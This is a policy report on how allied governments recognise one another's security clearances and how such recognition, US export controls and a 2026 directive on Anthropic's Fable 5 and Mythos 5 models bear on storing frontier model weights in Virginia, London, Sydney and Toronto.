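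## Mutual recognition and a model held in several allied countries

An American lab may want copies of its weights in several allied countries, to serve customers there or let local teams work on the model directly. British officials have no power to inspect a data centre in Virginia, so they would have to rely on American officials' judgement of it. Governments already do this for classified contracts through mutual recognition, in which one government accepts a clearance that another has issued instead of repeating the checks.

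### How one government confirms a clearance to another

Recognition usually depends on a bilateral security agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's classified information. Canada has such agreements or arrangements with 24 countries, including Australia, the UK and the United States, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *International contract security requirements*. It also has them with NATO, the European Union and the European Space Agency.

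Each country has a national or designated security authority that deals with its foreign counterparts. The Contract Security Program handles requests involving those counterparts for Canadian companies, and the Industry Security Assurance Centre (ISAC) handles them for British defence suppliers.

Suppose a cleared Canadian company wants to subcontract Secret work to a software firm in Leeds. Under the procedure in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Requesting foreign security assurances*, the company gives Canadian officials the firm's address, the contract number and the level of access it needs. It also gives details such as each person's date of birth, citizenship and employer. The officials then obtain a foreign security assurance, the British authority's confirmation that the firm and its staff meet the contract's requirements. If the firm has no clearance, British officials must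 clear it first. Canadian officials give the same kind of assurance when a Canadian company bids for classified work abroad.

According to the Australian Department of Defence, a foreign firm accredited under a security agreement with Australia does not have to join the Defence Industry Security Program (DISP), even for work that would otherwise require membership. With a recognised British clearance, the firm in Leeds might be able to work on an Australian SECRET project without setting up an Australian company.

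### What a recognised clearance does not allow

Canadian officials learn from an assurance that the firm in Leeds can protect Secret files, but the assurance does not entitle the firm to receive any. They must still approve the release and transfer of the information, and each engineer must need it for their work. The assurance would not cover the firm's second office either, because a British clearance applies to one site.

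Visits need separate approval. For an engineer from Leeds to discuss the work in Toronto, the firm's security officer confirms the engineer's clearance on a request form, and a British visits office forwards it to the Canadian authorities. Canada, Australia and the United States each require six weeks' notice, and the Ministry of Defence advises adding a week for its own checks. Visitors to Britain must apply 20 working days ahead. The British authority responsible for the work decides whether the visit is justified and what the visitor may see.

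A seven-week wait for a visit is as long as the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases in 2026, according to a count cited by R&D World (2026), so an engineer could apply to discuss one model and arrive as the lab released the next. A lab could avoid some of this delay by requesting recurring visits, which can continue for up to a year under one approval, but that approval covers only the sites and subject named at the start.

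Moving classified material also requires advance notice. ISAC needs five working days' notice before a British employee carries material by hand to Australia or the United States, and two working days' notice for Canada. It needs ten days when it must approve a plan to ship material to any of the three countries.

These procedures are similar across countries partly because the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group agrees on common forms and procedures. Its members are the security authorities of nearly all NATO countries and several others, including Australia and Japan. The group does not clear companies itself.

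### One model in Virginia, London, Sydney and Toronto

Suppose the American lab wants to keep the same weights in data centres in all four cities. The table compares two cases. In the first, the lab trained the model on SECRET data under an American government contract, and all four governments have joined the project. In the second, the model is the lab's ordinary commercial product.

| What governments would have to accept from one another | If the weights are classified | If the weights are commercial |
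|---|---|---|
| Site | Covered. Each government clears the site in its own country and confirms this to the others | Not covered. No government has cleared the sites |
| Staff | Covered. Each authority confirms the clearances it has granted | Not covered. The lab makes its own background checks |
| Ownership finding | Partly covered. A clearance reflects the host's own checks, but another government may need to make its own | Not covered |
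| Cyber certificate | Not covered. Each government approves the computers in its own country | Not covered. The national certificates are not interchangeable |
| Permission to send the weights | Separate. The United States must approve their release | Separate. American export rules may apply |

Even in the classified case, each of the lab's subsidiaries would have to meet its host country's rules on foreign ownership. Each agreement also covers only two countries, so London would normally need American consent before sending the American weights on to Sydney.

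In the commercial case, officials would have almost nothing to recognise, because the agreements protect only government information.

When no agreement covers the less sensitive information that Canada marks Protected A or B, Canadian officials can, in exceptional cases, write security clauses into a foreign supplier's contract. The clauses cover staff screening, buildings, computers, inspections and breaches. Governments that buy a lab's services could agree on similar clauses for its weights in all four cities. But Canada's clauses end with the contract they belong to, so under a similar arrangement the lab's duties might end while it still held the weights.

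### American export rules for model weights since 2025

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Faegre Drinker (2025) says the rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

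Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. The Trump administration announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule, according to Pillsbury, and never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, effective 19 November 2026. This removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore no longer has a general licence requirement specifically for weights.

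The November rule mainly concerns chips. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The restriction can also apply if the centre takes on such customers later. Before renting space in London, Sydney or Toronto, the lab should ask who else uses the data centre's chips.

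### A voluntary order and a compulsory directive

The American government can still restrict a particular model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

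The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners and does not authorise compulsory licensing. A lab can legally decline to take part, but if it takes part, American officials see the model before allied governments do. RUSI objects that nobody outside can see the criteria.

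Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much stronger step. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber security partners. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

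Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the case as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls four days later.

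The department could act this quickly because it used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation, as Lawfare explained. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The directive may have exceeded the department's powers. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user did not receive the technology or source code. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raised a related doubt, since the department has said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a "release". A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

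These objections mostly concern remote access. Sending a full copy of the weights to London looks much more like an ordinary export, so the lab would probably have a weaker case if the department tried to stop the transfer.

A similar directive would disrupt all four sites. The lab could not send an improved model to London, Sydney or Toronto without a licence. The copies already there would stay, but British, Australian and Canadian staff could not use them. A British engineer working in Virginia would also lose access. Clearances from allied governments would not help, because the June directive initially had no exception for people who held them.

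### What allies have been promised

In early June, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later because of the directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

G7 leaders discussed a remedy that month, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued sharing was in the interest of both Europe and the United States, because their companies use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected.

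In late August, ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States went a little further and committed to working with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026).

Ministers' promises to one another do not oblige a lab to share its model. Less than a week after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* attributes the decision to the company, so it is not evidence that Washington blocked the tests.

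### How recognition for labs might work

The G7 and Five Country discussions were about who may use a model. The lab in four cities also needs governments to trust one another's checks on the places that hold its weights. Anthropic has called for a "shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard" for frontier developers and hopes its work with the American government can become a template for other countries. RUSI wants common standards for access to models across the industry. Neither explains how one country would accept another's inspection of a lab, so the three designs below are illustrations.

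**A common standard with national inspectors.** The four governments could agree on one set of requirements for protecting weights, perhaps based on RAND's SL4. Each would inspect the site in its own country and send the others its findings. This design is the closest to existing clearances, and the working group's common forms would be a useful starting point. The governments might struggle to agree on requirements because their cyber standards already differ, and inspectors might interpret the same rule differently. An Australian inspector could join some visits in Toronto to check that both countries apply the rules the same way.

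Governments could instead accept the finding of whichever partner had the strictest rules. The lab would go through one demanding assessment and avoid three others. This would work for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as who owns the parent company or whether its access-control software works. It would not work for buildings, because showing that a data centre in London is secure doesn't show that one in Toronto is. It would also be difficult to apply to staff, because no country's rules are the strictest for every person. In the earlier example of ten researchers, Britain and Australia each excluded people whom the other would clear.

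Under a **shared register**, each government would record which copies of the weights were in its country, who controlled them, when inspectors last visited and whether they had found serious faults. The lab would have to check the register before sending a new version to a site, much as companies check that a partner is still an authorised user under AUKUS. This would be the easiest design to start with, because each country could keep its own rules. But an entry would not show how thorough the inspection was, and a foreign intelligence service could use the register to choose a target, so governments would have to restrict who could read it.

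The governments could combine these designs by using the common standard for buildings and computers, accepting one finding on the parent company's ownership, and tracking copies of the model through the register.

### Whether the weakest site sets the level of protection

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the lab should usually spend its next pound on the weakest site. Suppose, with invented figures, that three of the sites each have a 1 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the fourth has a 10 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 13 per cent. Making the three better sites perfectly secure would reduce it only to 10 per cent, while bringing the fourth up to their standard would reduce it to about 4 per cent.

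In practice, the risks to the four sites would not be independent. The same administrators might manage all four, and an intruder who got into the Toronto site might reach the Virginia site through the connection the lab uses to send updates. A flaw in shared software would expose every copy of the model at once.

Recognition could make this worse if governments treated a weak site as equal to a strong one and stopped checking it. Any scheme should therefore let a government refuse to recognise a site, and require the lab to stop sending new versions of the model there until it fixes the faults. The governments would also need to report thefts to one another quickly, since a breach in Sydney would affect all of them.

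The lab might do better to keep fewer copies. It could store the full weights in Virginia and London and let staff in Sydney and Toronto use the model remotely. This would leave thieves fewer targets, but Australian and Canadian users would depend on a connection that the lab or a foreign government could cut.

### Whether allies would depend on American permission

Keeping a copy of the model in Sydney would give Australia only limited independence. The lab's American parent would have to obey a US export directive, and US controls can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Australia would also need the lab's engineers to keep the model running and up to date.

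Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute criticised Britain's reliance on early access, calling any British AI strategy that depends on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

Allies could try to build their own models. RUSI reports that a group of British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", but RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring full independence. Researchers at the University of Surrey think it is nearly impossible for Britain to compete directly with the United States and China because those countries invest so much. They recommend more modest ways for Britain to keep some freedom of action.

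The American government also has good reasons to care where the weights go. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. A foreign intelligence service that stole such a model from a poorly protected site in an allied country could use it against American networks. Stronger security could improve allies' access, because American officials might be more willing to let weights leave the country if they trusted the inspections abroad.

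In return, the allies could ask the Commerce Department to agree in advance to exempt recognised sites and their vetted staff from a directive like the one in June. The department's letter of 26 June shows that it can exempt chosen organisations and their foreign employees. But it could withdraw such a promise as quickly as it issued the directive. An exemption backed by an act of Congress, as the AUKUS one is, would be harder to reverse.
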